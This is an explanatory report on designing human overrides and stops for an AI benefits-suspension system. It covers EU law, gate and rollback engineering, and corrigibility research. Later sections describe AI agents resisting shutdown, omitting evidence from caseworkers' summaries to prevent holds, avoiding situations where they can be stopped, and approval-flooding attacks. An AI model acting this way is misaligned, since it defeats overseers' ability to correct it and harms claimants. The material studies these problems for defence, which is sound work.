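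Banks eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, whereas the agency finds out that a suspension was wrong only if someone investigates or the claimant complains. A single default proves little, however, so a bank needs many cases to judge one officer. The EBA tells banks to compare a model's performance before and after overrides, and to correct the practice if overrides have made its predictions significantly worse.

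### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many more kinds of decision than the banking rules but gives less detail about overrides. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Article 14 governs the design of these systems and so mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

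Under Article 14, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". At the agency, a caseworker could disregard a recommendation by deciding the case from the wage record alone, override it by replacing the suspension with a smaller deduction, and reverse it by restoring a payment after 02:00. According to the European Commission's text, the provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a given system needs is open to argument.

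A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a form of approval in advance. Recital 73 allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies have obvious uses for this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's protection.

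The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. For the benefits agency, these duties would require a capable owner for each path and a way to stop the whole system. They do not require a maximum override rate or any analysis of how overrides turned out. They also do not require reason codes, so an automatic log may show that someone removed a claimant at 21:00 without showing why.

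Organisations can easily mistake a list of job titles for compliance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that the law requires a competent person but nobody says who that person is. The Act deliberately leaves this open because deployers may organise their own staff. The agency therefore has to decide who that person is, and a specification for each override path is one way to do it.

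Article 27, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, will also require a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The written assessment must describe how the body will carry out human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. The agency could base much of its description of oversight on its three specifications.

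None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first group had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. As a public authority, the agency has until 2 August 2030 if its system is in use before 2 December 2027 and the design does not change significantly after that.

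Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of that draft, has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving a system to a safe state. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and reviews of who holds which oversight task. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a separate international draft, and following it would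 not by itself give a provider the same presumption.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

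At the agency, about 8,000 suspensions a month go ahead without any caseworker looking at them. These appear to be solely automated decisions, so the agency would probably need a law authorising them.

The other 2,000 are harder to classify. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By similar reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to those cases if the caseworker signs nearly everything the system recommends. But the judgment concerned two separate companies, and courts may treat a system and a caseworker within one agency differently.

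### Can the overseers do what the rules ask?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict decisions made only by algorithms, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green objects that all three rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The policies can then make matters worse, because a human overseer lends legitimacy to a flawed system and takes the blame when it fails.

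The AI Act is open to the same criticism. For example, Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a caseworker who is aware of it can still accept a doubled wage entry at the end of a long shift.

Green proposes that an institution should have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public would review this case before the institution could adopt the system. The benefits agency's budget assumed that caseworkers find 60% of errors when they spend ten minutes on each selected case. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to measure that rate before running the first batch.

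Such a test would be expensive, and an agency could make the result look better by testing its staff on easy cases. A poor manual process could also stay in place while officials gather evidence about its replacement. Still, the agency is better placed than anyone else to run the test, and claimants should not have to learn from missed payments that the safeguard does not work.

European regulators have not settled how much proof to demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Answering Green's objection would require an experiment, though a checklist could confirm that Case Hold has an owner.

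### A named person on every decision

Another proposal, from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), is to name who made each important decision. It is mainly for companies that develop advanced AI, but it would also make hospitals and factories that use AI accountable for their decisions. Before anyone acts on a decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. Someone would add the outcome later. A description of who is in control would also need a date, a number that outsiders can check, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

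The proposal comes with conditions, because naming a decision's owner changes little by itself. The owner must be senior enough for the name to matter. Objections must come before the decision, from people whose pay does not depend on its going ahead. These people need protection like that of Toyota workers, who may stop the production line without punishment. A serious failure must lead to a review. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that naming an owner is pointless if the record can change nothing.

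They want reviewers to judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time, even if it turned out badly. This matters for overrides because if the agency penalised caseworkers whenever a suspension they had held proved correct, caseworkers would stop holding doubtful cases, including some where the suspension was wrong.

Putting a caseworker's name on all 10,000 suspensions would make staff answerable for 8,000 files that nobody had opened. The agency would do better to name the director who decided that 8,000 cases a month may go through without review, because the director, unlike a caseworker, can change that rule. The proposal allows this, since it also covers the standing instructions that AI agents carry out.

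According to the World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Singapore's financial regulator has proposed making boards and senior managers answerable for AI risks in lending and fraud. A Malaysian proposal would require anyone who reviews an AI decision to have the power and skill to overturn it. A Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026 forbids blocking or switching off the means of human control over AI.

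Naming an owner who cannot act is worse than naming no owner, because everybody else believes that someone is in charge. Suppose the specification makes the duty manager the owner of Batch Stop, but only an outside contractor can halt the program, and the contractor requires a signed request during office hours. At 01:20 the duty manager sees 3,000 suspensions and rightly decides to halt the program, but cannot do it. The next morning, the manager's name is on the record beside 3,000 missed payments. Jarmak argues for assigning responsibility only where control exists. Here, the agency must either give the duty manager a working control or name an owner who has one.

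The power to override a decision also depends on what happens to people who use it. Some managers in Poland's job centres discouraged advisers from using their power to override. An agency could give every caseworker a Case Hold button and still get few holds if each hold lowered the caseworker's productivity score. The agency can test whether the owner of an override path is able to act by having the owner use it in a drill.

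### Emergency exceptions that become routine

Most rules need an exception for emergencies. Suppose the agency lets team leaders suspend a payment without the usual caseworker review if they suspect a fraudster is about to move the money abroad. In January, team leaders use this exception four times. By June, two caseworkers have left and files are piling up. An unopened case stays out of the batch, so team leaders start marking unopened files as urgent to clear the queue. They do this with 600 of the month's 2,000 selected cases. At the error rates assumed earlier, 105 of those 600 suspensions are wrong, and caseworkers would have stopped 63 of them.

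The specification for Case Hold still looks sound, and each use of the exception has a team leader's name on it. The fault shows only when someone counts the uses and asks why staff are using an exception meant for emergencies twenty times a day.

The AI Act has a useful model for controlling such an exception, because it saves police time without letting them avoid authorisation. When police want to use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect, the European Commission's text of Article 26 generally requires authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. Police may start without authorisation but must request it within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use.

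The agency could require a review officer to confirm each urgent suspension by the end of the next working day. If nobody did, the agency would automatically restore the payment. It could also set a maximum rate like the banks'. If team leaders used the exception more than twenty times in a month, the director would have to hire caseworkers, select fewer cases for review or suspend fewer people.

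## How an override takes effect in a running system

When a caseworker clicks "hold" to stop a claimant's payments from being suspended, the system at first just adds an entry to a database. The claimant gets paid only if another program reads that entry in time and skips the suspension.

### From a recommendation to a missed payment

From 02:00, the batch program works through the AI system's recommended suspensions one claimant at a time. For each, it instructs the payment system to mark the claim as suspended and withhold the money. Until the program sends that instruction, the suspension is only listed, and a caseworker can delete it without affecting the claimant.

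Tallam identifies seven points in an AI agent's work where a control could intervene. The agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the details and commits the action. The result comes back, and the system seals its record. The commit is the last point where a control can block the action without repairing something afterwards. At the agency, the commit is the instruction to the payment system.

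A *gate* holds an action until a condition is true or a person decides. A *binding gate* can block the action by every route, so it has to be placed where all the routes meet. Suspensions at the agency might come from the nightly batch, from team leaders handling urgent cases, and from an old script that IT runs after a power cut. All three send instructions to the payment system, so the gate belongs there. A gate inside the batch program would cover only the suspensions from the nightly batch.

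In an *advisory review*, a person can record a refusal, but this does not block the action. For example, the caseworker's screen might save "rejected" in the case notes, which the batch program never reads. The suspension then goes ahead despite the recorded refusal. The caseworker cannot tell from the screen whether the button controls a binding gate or only adds a note.

Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions reserved for people, and it failed in two ways. When components were missing, scripts could skip the step where they should have waited for a person. The queue also did not validate the commands it built, which made it less certain that the command that ran matched the proposal a person had reviewed.

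*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a remedy for the second failure. A gateway that the agent cannot reach writes the approval request from the exact action, the approver's phone signs a digital fingerprint of that action, and the gateway carries out only the stored version. This does not protect a tired approver, and flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in tests with a simulated human approver. Approval also cannot stop actions that the rules allow without it, such as the agency's 8,000 unreviewed suspensions a month. A check for holds in the payment system would cover those too.

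The gate should also be out of the AI's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that this is possible because a model only produces output, which a conventional program has to turn into an action. Revoking that program's password stops the action whatever the model writes, even if the model has no reason to accept an override.

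### Six ways to interrupt an action

Most access controls can only allow or deny a request. Tallam proposes six *interruption primitives*, basic operations that a control can apply to an agent's work. The table lists what each needs from the runtime, the software that runs the agent.

| Primitive | Input | Output | Runtime support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Current state, a condition for resuming, an optional timeout | A suspended action that can resume later | Saving the state and continuing from it |
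| Escalate | Current state, background, who should decide | A pending request; the action waits for the answer | Storing the request, notifying the decider, applying the answer |
| Narrow | Current state, permissions to remove | The agent continues with fewer permissions | Changing permissions during a task, in every system that checks them |
| Modify | Current state, proposed action, a rewriting rule | A changed action in place of the original | Substituting an action before it commits |
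| Defer | Current state, a condition, a deadline | The action resumes if the condition comes true in time; otherwise the control decides again | Watching for the condition |
| Roll back | Current state, an earlier checkpoint, a list of actions since then | The earlier state, after actions that undo outside effects | Saved checkpoints and a way to undo each effect |

A *hold* could be a pause or an escalation. In Tallam's definition, a paused action resumes when its condition comes true or when the timeout expires. If the agency built Case Hold as a pause with a ten-day timeout, a claimant whose file nobody settled could lose the payment on day eleven. An escalation avoids this problem because it waits for an answer.

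*Cancelling* removes the proposal. Tallam has no separate primitive for this and treats a refusal as an indefinite pause. The agency should keep cancelling separate from pausing, because an IT clean-up of old holds could let a paused suspension go ahead but not a cancelled one.

A caseworker *modifies* the action by replacing the suspension with an €80 deduction. Jarmak requires a new review when a change alters what the reviewer authorised. A team leader who approved the suspension has not approved the deduction, and the caseworker may have typed €800 by mistake. The final approval should therefore show the new amount. The record should keep both versions because Tallam's agent continues as if the modified action had been its own.

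*Narrowing* and *deferring* let some work continue. Once an agent has read a claimant's medical notes, narrowing could remove its permission to write to employers for the rest of the task. A deferral could let a suspension go ahead only if the employer confirms the wages by Friday. If the employer doesn't reply by then, the control makes a new decision.

Speed is no reason to leave out these checks, because the core of Tallam's test implementation reached each decision in a few millionths of a second. But Tallam has not tested the full design on a live agent, and argues, but has not formally proved, that six primitives are enough.

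### Stopping without causing more harm

A stop should prevent everything that has not yet begun. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives rules for harnesses, the programs that turn a language model's replies into actions. After a stop, the harness must not start any new tool or send the model any new request. It must also withdraw any open approval requests and stop helper agents. The harness should check for a stop before every tool and every request, because if it checks only once per step, a tool can still start after the stop.

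Even then, a command that is already running may continue. In three trials, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of a self-built harness. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Such a message is therefore poor evidence that a command has stopped, although three trials on one harness do not show how common the fault is.

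Perez adds that stopping an agent leaves in place the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent. If the duty manager uses Batch Stop at 02:07, the program starts no more suspensions. But the printing company may already have the whole night's letters. If so, hundreds of people whose payments are safe will get letters saying they have lost their payments.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control. An abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

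An example of this danger occurred in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when 80 to 100 of Baidu's self-driving taxis lost contact with the company's cloud platform, according to 凤凰网's news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Their "minimal risk" strategy then made them stop where they were, on main roads. Several vehicles ran into the backs of stationary cars. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back brought effective help. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more and adds that police reported no injuries.

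An automated insulin pump has no single safe response either. If a patient's blood sugar is falling, the pump should suspend delivery. If blood sugar is normal or high, a better response is to stop the automatic dosing but continue the steady background dose that the patient's doctor has set, because several hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

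A *safe state* is therefore a condition the system can stay in without the AI until people decide what to do next. Designers need a method of reaching it from any point at which somebody might press stop, and that method must not depend on the part that has failed. A draft Chinese standard, for example, would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection by itself. The EU's AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that it does not specify what counts as one.

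At the agency, the danger is a half-finished database change. For each claimant, the batch program marks the claim as suspended and then tells the payment system to withhold the money. If someone cuts the power between these steps, the file shows a suspension but the claimant is still paid. If the steps run in the opposite order, the same interruption stops the payment but leaves the file looking normal, so nobody at the agency can see why the money didn't arrive. When both entries are in one database, a *transaction* can make the two changes together or not at all. When they are in separate systems, the program should finish processing the current claimant, then stop and report which claimant that was.

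Many systems lack even a basic way for people to stop them. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Most physical-harm cases in which a stop was possible but absent lacked the technical means for one.

### Rollback and compensation

A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information from the changes it has made in the world. Engineers can restore the agent's information from a saved copy, but if the agent has already asked an employer about a claimant's honesty, restoring that copy will not make the employer forget the question.

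When a true rollback is impossible, the system can only use *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. Payment Restore, for example, sends the missing money, but the payment was still late. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an established method, the *saga*, which breaks a long task into small transactions and pairs each with an action that undoes it. If a later step fails, the system runs the undoing actions in reverse order.

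The order in which an override reverses a system's actions can matter. Suppose the agency's system suspends a payment, sends a letter and then opens a debt record for past overpayments. To reverse this, the agency should close the debt record first, then send a correction, then pay the arrears. If it paid the arrears first, the system might take the money straight back to cover the recorded debt.

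Compensation is weaker than a rollback in three ways, according to *AtomicFaaS* (2026). Other systems can see the original effects until the compensation runs, some effects are irreversible, and the result is at best equivalent to the earlier state. For example, if a claimant's rent payment has bounced, paying the claimant arrears does not cancel the bank's charge.

Compensation also needs separate permission. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling agents, does not compensate automatically and would treat each compensating action as a separate operation that must be authorized. For example, if a review officer may reverse a suspension but cannot send money on a Saturday, the claimant has to wait until Monday for the money.

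*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns against asking a language model to work out how to undo an action after a failure, because it may invent a method. Tallam proposes that designers specify the undoing step, or compensation, along with the original action, and require explicit authorisation for any action they cannot compensate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

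### Faults that defeat an override

A gate **fails open** if it lets actions through when one of its own parts breaks. Jarmak had a check meant to block any code change until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking changes when a program it needed was missing. The agency could make the same mistake if its payment system checked a separate server for holds and treated no response as "no hold".

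Under Tallam's default, an action does not proceed if a required check fails. This is sensible for suspensions, because an outage then costs the agency some money but no claimant loses a payment. It would be harmful for Payment Restore, because a broken check would keep money from people who are owed it. Designers therefore have to choose the response to a fault by asking which outcome is safe.

**A second route can bypass a hold.** The IT script that runs after a power cut may send suspensions without checking for holds. Permissions can also create a hidden route. Joshi lists cases in which an old "always allow" setting takes precedence over a newer ban, and proposes that software decide all refusals first and that no later rule reverse them. Joshi's own harness does not meet the first requirement.

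**An approval can stay in force after the facts behind it change.** Suppose a caseworker approves a suspension at 16:00, and at 19:00 the employer withdraws the duplicate wage entry behind it. If the record shows only "approved", the batch program will still carry out the suspension, based on wages the claimant never earned.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, prevent this in software development by treating each approval as a single-use receipt. An approval is valid only if a trusted person issued it for the same target and version, it covers the action, and it has not been used or gone out of date. In one case at their company, a programmer's new change cancelled an earlier approval, and the workflow did not reuse the old test results. The agency could tie approvals to the wage record and the amount, but it should leave out details such as a phone number so that trivial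 edits don't send cases back to the queue.

A program may wait thirty seconds for an objection and then continue, so a timeout counts as consent. For tasks that run with nobody present, Joshi's rule is to refuse immediately anything that would need a person's approval. Joshi also warns that if a request stays on the screen after a stop, somebody can still click "allow" and run the step. Requests therefore need to expire as refusals, and the "allow" button should stop working when they do.

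**The action is already under way.** Suppose the batch program sends a suspension and receives an error message. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error does not prove the action failed, because the payment system may have acted before the connection broke. Pang and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, treating "request accepted" as "done". If the batch program retries ten minutes later, it should first check whether the suspension already exists and whether a caseworker has since placed a hold.

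### A hold at 01:58

A caseworker finds a duplicate wage entry at 01:58, two minutes before the batch and three minutes after the written cutoff for Case Hold. The claimant is far down the list, and the batch program will reach the case at 02:20. The result depends on the design:

| Design | Effect of the hold | Is the claimant paid? |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses a copy of the list from 20:00 | None; the copy does not contain the hold | No |
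| The program reads the list at 02:00, but holds reach it at ten past each hour | None; the hold arrives ten minutes late | No |
| The program reads an up-to-date list once, at 02:00 | The program skips the claimant | Yes, but a hold at 02:01 would fail |
| The program checks for a hold just before each suspension | The program skips the claimant | Yes, and a hold at 02:15 would also work |
| The payment system checks for a hold and records the suspension in one transaction | The payment system rejects the suspension from any source | Yes, and a hold works until the suspension itself |
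| The screen accepts no holds after 01:55 | None; the caseworker sees a refusal | No, unless somebody stops the batch |

The first two designs are the most dangerous, because the screen can show "held" while the suspension goes ahead. If the system refuses late holds, the caseworker at least knows that the hold has failed. The caseworker can then phone the duty manager and prepare a Payment Restore for the morning. However, one duplicate entry may not justify stopping 330 suspensions.

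Even when the program checks before each suspension, a hold that arrives in the brief gap between the check and the instruction has no effect. Pang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their system. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions, closes a comparable gap by recording its decision and marking the approval as used in a single database transaction. The agency could do the same with holds and suspensions, and then drop the 01:55 cutoff, but only if both are in the same database. If an outside bank runs the payment system, some late holds will fail and the agency will have to send the money afterwards.

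In every design, the screen should show "hold requested" until the payment system confirms the hold. A caseworker who still sees "hold requested" at 02:00 knows that the claimant may need help in the morning.

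## Whether an AI system has reason to accept an override

A gate in the payment system blocks a suspension whether or not the AI cooperates, but an AI that can change other parts of the override path may still defeat the gate. The benefits agency's present system only scores files, and its scoring doesn't depend on whether the batch runs. Suppose the agency replaces it with an agent whose goal is to prevent as many overpayments as possible. The agent edits the batch program and writes the summaries caseworkers read. If the duty manager stops the agent at 01:20, it prevents no more overpayments that night. A plan that keeps the batch running therefore meets the agent's goal better than one that lets the manager stop it, although nobody gave the agent a goal of staying on.

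Such an agent could leave the gate alone and omit the duplicate wage entry from its summary, so that no caseworker sees a reason to place a hold. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such a system lets them change it or switch it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves their ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds new systems. An override that depends on anything the AI can alter is reliable only if the AI is corrigible.

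In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that having a goal is enough to make an agent resist shutdown. The agent may also have the goal of respecting what people ask. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something off the street but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm.

Thorstad reports that some AI models have interfered in tests with mechanisms meant to stop them. The leading study used a single task in which no serious harm was at stake, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in a follow-up. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that, in its own benchmark, a choice to keep running does not prove a motive of self-preservation. But if a system keeps running, the duty manager's attempt to stop it has failed, whatever the motive.

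### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a system gains by letting a person stop it. In their model, a system considering an action has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting for a person to allow it or switch the system off. The system aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly how good the action would be.

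Let *U* be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Without the person, the system can do no better than the larger of E[*U*] and 0. A perfectly rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the result is max(*U*, 0), and deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Its average must then be at least E[*U*] and at least 0:

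E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring to such a person is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the system thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the agency's agent proposes a suspension worth +10 if right and −20 if wrong, and estimates a 60% chance that it is right. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to a perfect caseworker has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the caseworker stops the suspension whenever it is wrong.

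### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the caseworker decides wrongly in 20% of cases. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the agent is 95% sure that the suspension is right, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to this caseworker only 7.4, so the agent no longer has a reason to defer.

| Agent's confidence | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect caseworker | Defer to one who errs in 20% of cases |
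|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The agent no longer has a reason to defer to this caseworker once its confidence passes about 89%. An agent that is 95% sure would defer only to someone who errs in fewer than about 9.5% of cases.

A caseworker can make deferring worse than acting only by stopping right suspensions. If the caseworker approves everything, including wrong suspensions, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting. At the 60% catch rate for wrong suspensions assumed earlier for a ten-minute review, an agent that is 95% sure a suspension is right gains by deferring as long as the caseworker stops fewer than about 6% of right ones. If a hurried caseworker catches only 15% of wrong suspensions, that limit falls to about 1.6%. Giving caseworkers the time and evidence to judge well therefore protects claimants directly and strengthens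 the agent's reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what to do and the toddler does not. For a system whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derive the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

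Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better. P(*C*) is the chance that the person reverses the system's best guess. The first term is large when the system is uncertain and the person's decisions follow the action's value closely. The second is the loss the system would expect if the reversals came at random.

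An overconfident system is therefore hard to correct. If the agency's agent is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time, it acts without asking and loses 2 points per case on average, whereas deferring to the imperfect caseworker would have gained 3.2. The Gemini agents described earlier were even more overconfident. Making the agent doubt everything would not help either, because it would refer all 10,000 suspensions to caseworkers who cannot review them properly.

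### Objections to the off-switch model

Even a very small error rate can remove an AI system's reason to defer to a human. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a customer. The assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 on average if the customer always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, because the customer misjudges their own wishes or the assistant mishears, booking without asking is better.

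One defence of the model is that a well-informed assistant should sometimes ignore an unreliable answer. Neth agrees, provided the assistant's confidence is justified. But the model was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the system's initial beliefs correctly, which is probably just as hard. Another defence is that the assistant would rarely fail to defer. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals, and that a single failure could do irreversible harm.

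Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. Under the model's other assumptions, free information never makes a system's choices worse on average, so the system always has reason to get the person's answer, but this doesn't give it a reason to obey. The agency's agent might consult a caseworker, be told "no" and go ahead anyway because it calculates that the caseworker is probably mistaken.

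Another assumption of the model is that the system's doubts cover everything it could be wrong about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. The faulty system is still unsure what the person values, but every possibility it considers favours carrying on, so an order to stop cannot change its plan. In 5% of cases it loses 50 points as a result. It can never earn more than 2, so on average it does more harm than good. Carey then hard-codes the system to obey a shutdown order, which raises the average score to 0.9, but the gain disappears if the system can avoid situations in which a person could give the order.

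*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the AI knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. New code crashes an old system, whereas old code merely fails on a new one. Even with a perfectly rational user, the average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

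Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer without loss to a person who has all the information the system has. But they also construct cases in which giving the person only some extra information makes the best policy defer less. The agency should therefore not assume that each new field on the caseworker's screen gives the system more reason to wait.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that deference based on uncertainty may not last. An agent that expects to learn the agency's standards from a year of caseworkers' decisions could calculate that its best plan is to avoid being stopped now, learn from those decisions, and then act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, where the off switch is the system's only source of information about what the person values. Arbital accepts that acting alone would do little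 harm if the agent ended up with the right values, but maintains that nobody knows how to write initial beliefs that would reliably lead to them. If those beliefs lead to the wrong values, people will most need to stop the agent when it is most certain and least willing to defer.

### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game covers a single decision. A system that learns by trial and error can also learn to avoid overrides if they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes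 brought in.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After an action, both update its estimated value using the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. For that next action, Q-learning uses the best one available, whereas Sarsa uses the one the robot actually performs. If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate and learns a low value for going outside. Q-learning leaves the forced stop out of its estimate because stopping was not the best action available.

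Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*: in the long run it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa needs a small change to gain this property. It must update its estimate using an action the robot would have chosen itself. The proof requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to try every action in every situation. They also treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its surroundings. If the agency recorded each hold as a failed suspension and trained its agent on those records, the agent could learn to favour cases that caseworkers rarely check.

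Safe interruptibility is not useful in every setting. The robot would keep going out in the rain, and someone would have to keep fetching it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, which the agent should take into account so that it leaves its work in good order.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to change the agent's goal so that it loses nothing by being stopped. Soares and colleagues show that a fixed reward for shutting down does not work well. The agent gains by preventing the stop if the reward is too low, and if it is too high, the agent gains by being stopped and might do damage so that somebody shuts it down.

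*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, set out, adjusts the reward to match what the agent would lose. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action *a*, and then somebody may press the button. If nobody does, the agent pursues its normal goal, U<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, it pursues a shutdown goal, U<sub>S</sub>, and receives a correction:

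*f*(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*].

Suppose the agency's agent expects 100 points from running the batch and 10 from shutting down properly. The correction adds 90 points to the value of shutting down, so both outcomes are worth 100. If a longer list raises the batch's value to 150, the correction rises to 140. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the manager away from the button.

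The method has two known defects. First, the agent has no reason to make sure that anything it builds can also be stopped. If it writes a new batch program, and making that program obey Batch Stop would lower the agent's score by even one point, the agent leaves the feature out, because the correction makes up for any resulting loss if somebody presses the button.

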